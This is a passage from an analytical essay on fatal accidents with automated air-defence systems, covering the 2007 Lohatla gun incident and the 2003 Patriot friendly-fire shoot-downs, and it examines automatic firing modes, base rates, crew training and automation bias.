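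Within days, people were suggesting that software was to blame. An army spokesman told reporters he assumed the problem was mechanical, but he also called the gun "computerised". Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company that had worked on two upgrade programmes for South Africa's air defence artillery in the 1990s, told the South African technology news site ITWeb that he doubted the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers had put up two steel poles with a rope between them to stop it swinging, and the gun knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of this model, and that South Africa had automated it anyway, without the manufacturer's help because of the arms embargo. Abroad, The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked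 whether a software glitch had made the gun go out of control.

The army's board of inquiry came to a different conclusion in January 2008. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the board found a broken pin between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. With the pin broken, the lever could be set to manual while the motor still drove the gun, which would explain how a gun on manual could swing under power. The same kind of pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army examined its 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests, and the army took the guns out of service until it had finished the inquiry.

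The sheared pins are good evidence of a mechanical failure, because a software fault wouldn't by itself explain them, and a police investigation also ruled out software. The investigation ruled out negligence too, but the official account is weaker on that point. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported Young's reply that the crews had apparently not fitted end-stops, solid blocks that keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc. He said these would also have cut the power to the drive. If he is right, the gun swung because a pin broke, but the missing end-stops let it swing far enough to kill people. Young had worked on the upgrades, so he had an interest in the argument, but he had asked about end-stops in October, before anyone had published a cause.

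Outsiders cannot settle this from the inquiry. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) covered opposition demands for the full report, which Lekota had promised to make public. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete but did not release it. An opposition member asked about static safety pins that should have limited the gun's field of fire, much the same question as Young's.

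On the official account, no computer chose a target at Lohatla. The crews were shooting at objects on the ground, and the gun was on its least automated setting. On that account, the shooting was not an early case of a robot killing soldiers, as people sometimes describe it, and the deaths did not come about by any of the three routes by which the machine-against-machine rule can lead to harm. They are still relevant to making such guns safe, because a solid block works whether the fault is in the software or in a pin.

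### Why there is no accident rate

For most of its time in service, Phalanx has had little to shoot at outside tests and exercises. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, records that in early trials testers fired several kinds of missile at the destroyer *Cunningham* and the gun shot down every one. In 1977, under heavy jamming, it picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands.

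The first reported case of a US warship using Phalanx against a Houthi weapon came in January 2024, when the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a missile in the Red Sea. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) gives the distance in its headline. A missile travelling at 0.3 kilometres per second covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. Phalanx is a last-ditch gun, so it gets few chances to fire if the outer defences work. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that US destroyers and aircraft had shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles since the previous October, all with other weapons as far as had been reported.

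One interception can still outweigh the harm done by many stray rounds. In 1987, missiles killed 37 sailors on USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was in standby. A fair comparison would also have to count deaths that happened because the gun was off, but nobody knows how many of those 37 sailors it would have saved.

The list of accidents is also incomplete, and accidents that hurt nobody are even easier to miss than fatal ones. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II Resulting in Fatalities* includes a sailor struck by a landing craft in Thailand in 2002 but omits Kirtley. The command warns that a comprehensive version of another of its lists, which covers casualties not directly caused by the enemy, would take many years of archival research. Histories of Phalanx also mention a 1983 exercise in which debris from a drone hit the frigate USS *Antrim*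 and killed a civilian instructor.

Even a complete list of accidents would not give a rate without some measure of how much the guns were used. If half of the roughly 850 guns built by 2017 had been in service in an average year since 1980, they would have accumulated about 20,000 gun-years, and the *El Paso*, *Jarrett* and *Yugiri* accidents would amount to about one per 6,500 gun-years. But that total includes time when the guns were switched off in harbour and endangered nobody. Only *Jarrett*'s gun was definitely in automatic mode, and navies do not publish how much time the guns spend in that mode. If the share was 1 per cent, there was one such accident in 200 gun-years of automatic operation. If it was 0.1 per cent, there was one in 20.

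## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied jets, killing the three airmen aboard. Between the two shoot-downs, the pilot of a third jet fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. These are the best-documented cases of an air defence system and its crew mistaking aircraft for missiles. A Pentagon review also published the number of missiles Patriot faced and the number of friendly flights around it, figures that are missing for the gun accidents.

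### Only missiles on the target list

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, conducted the review. The full report is classified, but the summary is public. Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range kind that armies fire at troops and bases. It "had no assigned air defense role", although its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles.

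All three airmen were killed by a system that had only missiles on its target list. Commanders had applied the machine-against-machine rule almost strictly, and nobody had widened it. But Patriot crews could apply the list only to the labels on their screens, which had shown the airmen's aircraft as missiles.

No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, asked the newspaper why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since anything in the sky had to be American or British. The crews would have answered that they were shooting at missiles. Coyle's point still suggests a useful check, because with no enemy aircraft flying, any track that might be an aircraft was almost certainly friendly.

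Some soldiers already knew that the labels were unreliable. Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter, lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion and described what he saw in *Blue On Blue*. Soldiers in the command post were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often the radar showed missiles where there was nothing, and Raytheon's trainer couldn't reproduce the fault for practice. A battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem earlier, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

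The Army had older evidence too. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, wrote that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, and that later software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem.

### The Tornado

The first jet was a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An RAF board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the jet's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings.

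At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, which was still 22 March in Britain, the Tornado had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet. A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The descending jet's flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. Their IFF query got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

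Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many such missiles available around the world. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis that reanalyses the accident, attributes this breadth to the Army stationing Patriot in many countries. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed.

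The lack of an IFF reply was one of the computer's criteria for classifying a track as a missile. When the crew checked the Tornado's track, the same missing reply seemed to confirm that classification. The RAF board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF then in use, would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

The jet probably failed to reply because of a power failure in its IFF equipment. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before take-off and found it working, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any IFF query during the mission. Some power failures didn't trigger a cockpit warning, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for flying home without IFF.

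The battery had a second way to query the jet, Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. As McCarthy points out, this left the battery with a single means of identification, which failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed this might have made the codes harder to get. The lack of equipment also kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture, which might have led them to recognise the track as a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

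The British summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters, not that it was in automatic mode. The summary does not give the battery's mode, but it describes a crew that had time to decide and then launched. Hawley, however, writes that commanders responded to the accident with a measure that let Patriot "remain in automatic engagement mode", so at least some batteries were using automatic mode. If the crew did approve the shot, the two deaths are only weak evidence against automatic fire.

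The British and American findings differ mainly in emphasis. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It blamed the misidentification on the jet's transponder, found no negligence and disciplined no one. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes. It counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the missile criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications and the planning of air routes. On the day the summary came out, Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament in a written statement that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

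The British account is the more useful of the two for preventing another accident. Transponders will occasionally fail in any large fleet of aircraft, and a safe system has to cope when one does. The board's finding on air routes supports the same conclusion. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published heights and speeds, contrary to early reports that it had strayed from its approved path. The people who wrote those procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

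### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. According to Central Command's first statement, reported by Fox News, the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board later said the pilot had believed the battery belonged to the enemy.

The Patriot crew may not have been at their screens. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that they had left the system to run automatically while they took cover, and StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that they were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. Neither article explains where this information came from, and the official summaries don't mention it. If it's true, the battery was for a time not a supervised autonomous system, because nobody was there to stop it.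 It would also be an ordinary kind of failure, since soldiers under mortar fire have a good reason to leave a vehicle. A rule that depends on someone watching the screen needs to cover what happens when they leave.

Other pilots had also been getting nervous. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an air war history by Lambeth, who reports that more than a few aircrews had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the AWACS radar aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. A pilot with seconds to react to a radar is in much the same position as a Patriot crew that sees an incoming missile on its screen. In this case the F-16 pilot fired first, using the same type of weapon that the Tornado had appeared to be a day earlier.

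### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, named American Patriot missiles as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home. Soon after midnight on 2 April, he was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* from a bombing mission. Patriot missiles hit his jet near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed him.

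By then commanders had put the launchers on standby while leaving the computers in automatic mode. After the Tornado was shot down, they wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired again, but they did not want to give up automatic mode, which Hawley considers necessary against ballistic missiles. The computer could still classify a track as a missile and select it for attack, but it couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

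According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target.

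In Hawley's account, the tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command centre, then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning it as a preparation. In semi-automatic mode, the launchers would have become ready and the computer would have waited for approval. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track that it was allowed to attack, so the system fired as soon as the first launcher was ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

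Soldiers used standby to indicate whether a launcher was prepared, but since the Tornado shoot-down it had also been the only thing preventing the computer from firing. An order to take the launchers off standby therefore both readied them and allowed the computer to fire. Turning the key on the destroyer USS *Ramage* in Auto-Special similarly released a missile within seconds, but the officer who turned it knew that. In the Patriot case, the switch and the computer that controlled the mode were at the battery, while the person giving the order was somewhere else.

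Riggs's sources in the Army described the same mechanism. They said the order "cocked the gun", and two missiles launched before the battery's crew could open the display that shows whether a target is flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. The research organisation CNA (2018), whose analyst Larry Lewis had briefed the Defense Science Board, also says that the operator ordered the launchers switched on without examining the track information, and that an automatic launch followed a few seconds later.

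Central Command's public summary differs on this point. According to The Washington Post, it said the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts also differ on what the radar had found.

| Account | What the batteries were tracking | What the command centre ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, in The Washington Post | White's jet, which operators took for a missile | A launch of two missiles |
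| Riggs | White's jet, displayed as a convincing ballistic missile | Launchers on, which set off an automatic launch |
| CNA | White's jet, which the system misclassified as a ballistic missile | Launchers on, which set off an automatic launch |
| Hawley | A false missile track caused by radar interference | Launchers to ready, with no intention of firing yet |

CNA, Hawley and Riggs give a more convincing account of the order than Central Command's summary does. They explain how the launch came about, and CNA and Hawley both knew the official investigations well. In Central Command's version, people looked at a wrong label and chose to fire, whereas in the others nobody chose to fire at that moment, and the system's automatic mode was a direct cause of White's death.

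### A misread jet or a missile that was never there

It is less clear what the batteries were tracking. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but ten years later he described a false track that matched no real missile. In his later account, the PAC-3 interceptor, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the target, searched for the missile, found nothing and homed in on White's jet instead.

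If CNA is right that the system misread the jet itself, quickly checking the track's speed might have exposed the mistake. Riggs says Iraqi missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, much faster than a jet cruising home. If the track was false, with no real aircraft or missile behind it, its displayed speed could have matched a missile's, and checking it would have helped much less. The crew would then have fired at something that did not exist and hit White because he was flying nearby, making him closer to a bystander than to a misidentified target.

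A third explanation combines parts of the other two. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, starts from how radar measures distance. A radar times the echo of its own pulse. When two similar radars track the same aircraft, one of them can receive the other's pulse after it has bounced off the aircraft and treat it as one of its own echoes. If that pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the true echo, the radar places a second object farther away by

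300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2 = 15 km.

At certain aircraft heights and distances between the radars, the height, speed and rate of descent of this ghost closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. The track would then be false, as Hawley says, but a real aircraft would have caused it, which would also explain why there was a jet nearby for the seeker to find. Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, offered the idea as a guess. Investigators had little data to test it with because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic recorders had been working.

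Whatever the cause, each new report made the mistake more convincing. Central Command found that the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Their confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent. If each of two batteries wrongly reports a missile once in 1,000 tracks, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about the same track only once in a million. But these batteries had the same kind of radar and software, covered the same airspace and reported to the same centre. A fault that caused a false report from one was likely to cause the same false report from the other, so the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

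CNA reports that an E-3 AWACS aircraft had tracked the two jets and reported them as friendly. When the coalition's Patriot force was preparing to fire, it was tracking the same jets as unknowns, and nobody had matched its tracks to those from the E-3.

A second Patriot crew avoided the same mistake that night. According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18's classification change from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited, looked at the flight data and held their fire. Their decision shows that people could catch this kind of error when they had the chance to look. It is not evidence that the forward crew was careless, because the southern battery was farther back and had more time. The next day the forward battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with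 the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. When Central Command released its summary, more than 20 months after the shoot-down, a spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The summary did not explain how the operators mistook the jet for a missile.

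The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, so a battery needed permission for each shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can answer such a request. Iraq fired no more missiles at targets Patriot was defending, so the restriction was never tested against an attack. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

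Commanders narrowed the permission after each shoot-down, which is evidence of containment. But their first attempt added a safeguard without making sure that the people using it knew how it worked, and it failed ten days later.

### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board attributed both shoot-downs and the F-16 incident to complicated chains of failures, though it often had too little data to establish the exact causes. It still identified three shortfalls, the first of which was in identification friend or foe (IFF).

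Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. One reason for the failures, according to an Army lessons-learned briefing obtained by Government Executive, was that so many units in exercises queried the same aircraft that the aircraft's transponders jammed. Both documents recommended adding procedural methods, which for the Defense Science Board included safe return corridors. CNA notes that planners had decided not to set these up around Karbala.

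A working IFF would have saved the Tornado, but it might not have saved White. If his jet produced a ghost track, a query to that track would have gone unanswered because no aircraft was there to reply.

The second shortfall was in shared awareness. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis ships lacked the links and software to exchange their data and agree on which track was which, though people tended to assume they could. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", able to talk only to its battalion headquarters, and sometimes barely able to do that. Both shoot-downs fit this description. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link of its own to headquarters, because the equipment had not arrived. The units that shot down White had links, but nobody had matched their track to the friendly one. The Army briefing's advice to "avoid autonomous fire units" probably concerned this shortfall too.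 The British summary uses "autonomous" for batteries cut off from headquarters, which makes that meaning more likely than Government Executive's reading of the advice as a warning against automatic mode.

The third problem was that Patriot operated largely automatically and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would need such a design, but found it poorly suited to Iraq, where nine ballistic missiles arrived over 30 days among about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support them.

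The shortfalls may be listed in order of how easy they were to state plainly. Better IFF and data links would help any air defence crew, including one that aimed by hand. Only the last shortfall concerns how work is divided between people and computers, and it explains why misidentifications led so quickly to missile launches.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, which was a problem in its own right. Even if a classifier is very accurate, a large share of its alarms will be false when what it is meant to detect is rare, or in statistical terms, has a low *base rate*.

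Suppose, as an invented figure, that the system misreads one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile and recognises every real missile. Over the whole war it would misread

41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1 aircraft.

With the nine real missiles, the screens show about 13 "missiles", of which about 4 are friendly aircraft. The next case changes only the number of missiles the enemy fires, with the same software, crews and number of flights.

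| Real missiles | Friendly aircraft misread as missiles | Friendly share of all "missiles" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | about 4 | 31 per cent |
| 90 | about 4 | 4.4 per cent |
| 900 | about 4 | 0.45 per cent, or fewer than 1 in 200 |

An operator who trusts the missile label is wrong almost a third of the time in a war with nine missiles, as in 2003, but almost never in one with 900, which is closer to what Patriot's designers had prepared for. To keep friendly aircraft to 1 per cent of the objects labelled as missiles in 2003, the system could have misread no more than about one sortie in 450,000.

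Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly jets. One mistake fewer would have made it 1 in 10, so the percentage is only a rough guide. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), a short piece about a *60 Minutes* investigation, gives three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. The third was presumably the F-16 incident, in which the jet fired at the battery, so Hawley's count is the better measure of how often Patriots fired at friendly jets.

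Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, about half the error rate in the invented example. The rate looks even lower per encounter between an aircraft and a Patriot unit. If every sortie had passed each of the roughly 60 units once, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters and one mistaken engagement for every 1.2 million. The real number of encounters is unknown, though the Defense Science Board also put the possible total in the millions. With that many encounters, a system can have a very low error rate and still kill three people in a month.

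These rates count only the mistakes that ended in a launch, so they understate the software's errors. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 200, a deliberately low guess, then about 96 per cent of all the "missiles" on Patriot screens were false, and the crews and their commanders held fire on nearly all of the false ones. In that case the computer's labels were much worse, and the people's decisions much better, than the 18 per cent figure implies. Some of the 200 may have been repeat tracks of the same aircraft, and many corresponded to nothing in the sky, so they endangered a pilot only if a battery launched an interceptor at them.

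The crews may still have been right to keep shooting. Suppose a crew in the nine-missile war can only fire at every track labelled a missile or at none. Firing at all of them destroys about four friendly jets and kills about eight people, assuming two in each jet. Holding fire lets nine missiles through, which is slightly worse if each missile kills one person on average. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, which could have killed more. The Army credited the first intercept of the war with protecting an assembly area that held 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

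But crews could usually take a third option and spend some of the available seconds checking. The battery south of Karbala did so and spared the second F/A-18. In the 900-missile war, the same pause would nearly always confirm the system's classification while the next missile came closer. With nine missiles in a month, a pause was much more likely to save a pilot and much less likely to delay the next shot.

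## What the Patriot reviews found about the people supervising the system

The battery south of Karbala looked at the flight data and held its fire. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of US Army air defence, wanted to know why other crews had not done the same. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make them vigilant at the right moment. He wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where the two shoot-downs were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again. Psychologists from the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading documents from the boards of inquiry, watching crews train and interviewing people around Fort Bliss, the Army's air defence centre in Texas.

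Hawley worked on the project from the start, and most of what outsiders know about the crews comes through him. The boards' reports are classified, and their verdict on training is public mainly in phrases he quotes. He was not neutral, since he had argued for most of Patriot's life against relying on automatic mode. But nine years before the shoot-downs, in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994), he had already named loss of awareness and loss of skill as the two main dangers of badly designed automation. The Defense Science Board's recommendations on operator control and training also matched the laboratory's.

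### From operating to supervising

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) begins by describing how the operator's job has changed. In older air defences, a crew worked on targets by hand, one at a time. A Patriot operator supervises a computer that does most of this work, and knows the air battle mainly through what it displays.

The Patriot reviews use a ten-level scale of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode matches level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. Its automatic mode matches level 6, where the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. If the operator is not paying attention, the missile launches in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic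 mode.

Designers often automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, a practice Hawley and his co-authors call undisciplined automation. On Patriot, this left operators mostly watching the screen and stepping in when the computer got something wrong. Research on vigilance suggests that even highly motivated people struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little is happening. In Iraq, nine ballistic missiles arrived in 30 days, an average of one every 80 hours across the whole theatre. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but an operator can fill in a log without taking in what it means.

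When something goes wrong, an operator who has not been following events must first work out what is happening, and may have lost the skill to respond. Hawley and colleagues repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's worry that the first people to supervise an automated system still have skills from working by hand, but their successors never acquire them. Better software does not necessarily help. In one experiment they cite, more reliable automation did more damage when it eventually failed.

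A supervisor also needs ways to influence the computer, which Hawley calls "decision leverage points". Patriot's automatic mode had few of them. A useful one might have let the operator tell the computer to wait for a second source of evidence on one doubtful track while it dealt with the others. Without such a control, commanders in 2003 resorted to putting launchers on standby.

### How automatic mode became normal

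Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way of using Patriot even before it entered service. Hawley's early studies, from the late 1970s, supported the opposite view. He thought the computer's rules for engaging aircraft were too "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army took the same view in its guidance when it fielded Patriot in 1984, and kept automatic mode as an option for some kinds of Cold War attack.

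From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, which was a reasonable decision for one type of target. According to Hawley, the Army then concluded much more broadly that the system could be trusted. Critics such as Postol disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, so even the success behind this confidence was uncertain. After the war the Army put less experienced people in the crews and gave them less training.

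By 2003, Patriot's culture emphasised, in Hawley's words, "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had revealed misclassified tracks, but the findings did not reach operator training or the units' written procedures. Developers looked for technical fixes and assumed that operators would compensate in the meantime, without testing whether they could. Users still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

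*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites official Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default. Eighteen years earlier, the Army had advised against using that mode.

An emergency setting had become routine, which is one sign of drift. The Army had kept the machine-against-machine rule and added no new targets, but it had loosened its supervision of the system, and that was enough to put pilots at risk.

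### Drills in place of expertise

The Army's board of inquiry said that training emphasised "rote drills" at the expense of judgement, and that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, attribute this to the Army teaching crews to fight an air battle in much the same way as it taught them to pack up and move the battery. Moving a battery takes a fixed sequence of steps, and a soldier who performs each one correctly has done the job. In an air battle, the next step depends on what the tracks are doing, and several sequences may lead to the same good result. A trainee could pass every item on the checklist, they write, and still be "clueless" about the battle.

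Unit exercises were also flawed because crews played through scenarios without an expert to explain why a decision had been good or bad. The laboratory recommended what psychologists call deliberate practice, in which a coach gives the trainee progressively harder cases and corrects each attempt.

That takes a long time. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate of 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time effort, to turn a novice into an entry-level expert, and another of 10,000. These are rough figures, and they depend on what counts as an expert. Still, suppose a soldier spends 18 months in a Patriot control van and gets ten hours of real practice a week (both invented figures). That comes to

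78 weeks × 10 hours = 780 hours,

or about 16 per cent of the lower estimate. Army personnel practices then moved people to other jobs, and often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts at the battery and in the battalion's command centre.

The US Navy had gone through a similar reassessment after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. More than ten years of research led it to train Aegis crews, both individually and as teams, to adapt their decisions to ambiguous situations. The Army's human-factors reviews of Patriot used none of this work, and Hawley found no mention of the *Vincennes* in them, although researchers had discussed the case widely. He counts his own profession among those who missed the problem. Its early reviewers concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires, and continued to treat Patriot as a manual system after it had stopped being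 one.

### What counts as automation bias

The laboratory called the crews' error *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add the condition that people rely on the machine more than its reliability warrants. Accepting every missile label would therefore be bias in a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, but could be sound practice in a war with 900 missiles.

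The error can be one of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, or one of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning of it.

Several other faults can produce the same launch, and each needs a different remedy.

| Explanation | What happens in the control van | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The crew has time and evidence to question the label but does not look | Practice with wrong labels, and displays that prompt a check |
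| Poor training | The crew looks but cannot tell what the data mean | Longer training on hard cases |
| Time pressure | The crew would look but has to decide first | Earlier detection, or checks made in advance |
| Command climate | The crew has doubts but fires because that is what commanders expect | Different orders, and support for crews that hold fire |

Hawley's evidence supports the last row as much as the first. He insists that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues more generally that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions, not with a bias in the individual operator. An outside observer could not tell an obedient crew from a biased one, but a course on cognitive bias would do little to change how the obedient crew acts.

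Accounts of the Tornado case also differ on how much time the crew had. The RAF board's summary gave about one minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that the decision took less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different periods, perhaps the whole approach and the final window for a shot, but neither account explains the difference. A minute is enough to call a neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds a crew can do little more than read the label and send an IFF query. If the crew had only ten seconds, time pressure would explain most of what happened.

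### Whether an attentive crew would have done better

A more basic objection to blaming automation bias is that a careful crew might have fired too. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado did check the label, but it got no reply to its IFF query and had no other means of identification. The F/A-18 case is similar if the missile track was false, because the crew's display might not have shown the error.

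A check is useful only if a friendly aircraft and a missile would give different results. In the earlier invented case, 9 of 13 missile labels are correct and 4 belong to friendly jets. If all 4 jets have dead transponders, a crew that queries every track by IFF gets no replies, and the friendly share stays at 4 in 13, or 31 per cent, however careful the crew is. If the crew also has a feed from another radar that recognises 3 of the 4 jets and never mistakes a missile for a jet, one friendly jet remains among ten labels, and the share falls to 10 per cent.

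The objection is strong for the Tornado, but it does not fully excuse the crews. The RAF board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, and a crew that knew about the misclassifications seen in tests would have had a reason to wait. The southern battery used information from its own screens to spare the second F/A-18. Automation bias therefore plausibly contributed to both shoot-downs, but the public record doesn't show that it was the deciding cause of either. Training crews to doubt the computer's classification would also have worked much better alongside the data links that the Defense Science Board wanted.

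### What the experiments show

Nobody can test whether more sceptical crews would have acted differently in 2003, so the evidence that people over-trust machines has to come mainly from experiments. The best known are the simulated flight tasks that the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran in the 1990s. In one, some participants monitored the instruments unaided, while others also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. The group with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Because participants had accurate information available, the experiment is much clearer evidence of automation bias than either shoot-down.

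A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show the bias, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it. If so, the laboratory's main remedy for Patriot could reduce the problem but would not remove it.

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question with a military task and a far larger sample. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Each person had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and each picture was shown for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

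People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Trust seemed to increase with a little knowledge of AI and decrease with a lot. That would fit Patriot crews who knew the routines but not the software's faults, though the survey measured knowledge of AI in general, not of any one system.

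These percentages count changed answers, and some of the changes may have been corrections. In practice, the average participant got 2.65 pictures out of 5 right, or 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. People who do barely better than chance have good reason to take advice. Participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst whom the survey described as extensively tested and trained, so some of the switching was deference to advice in general.

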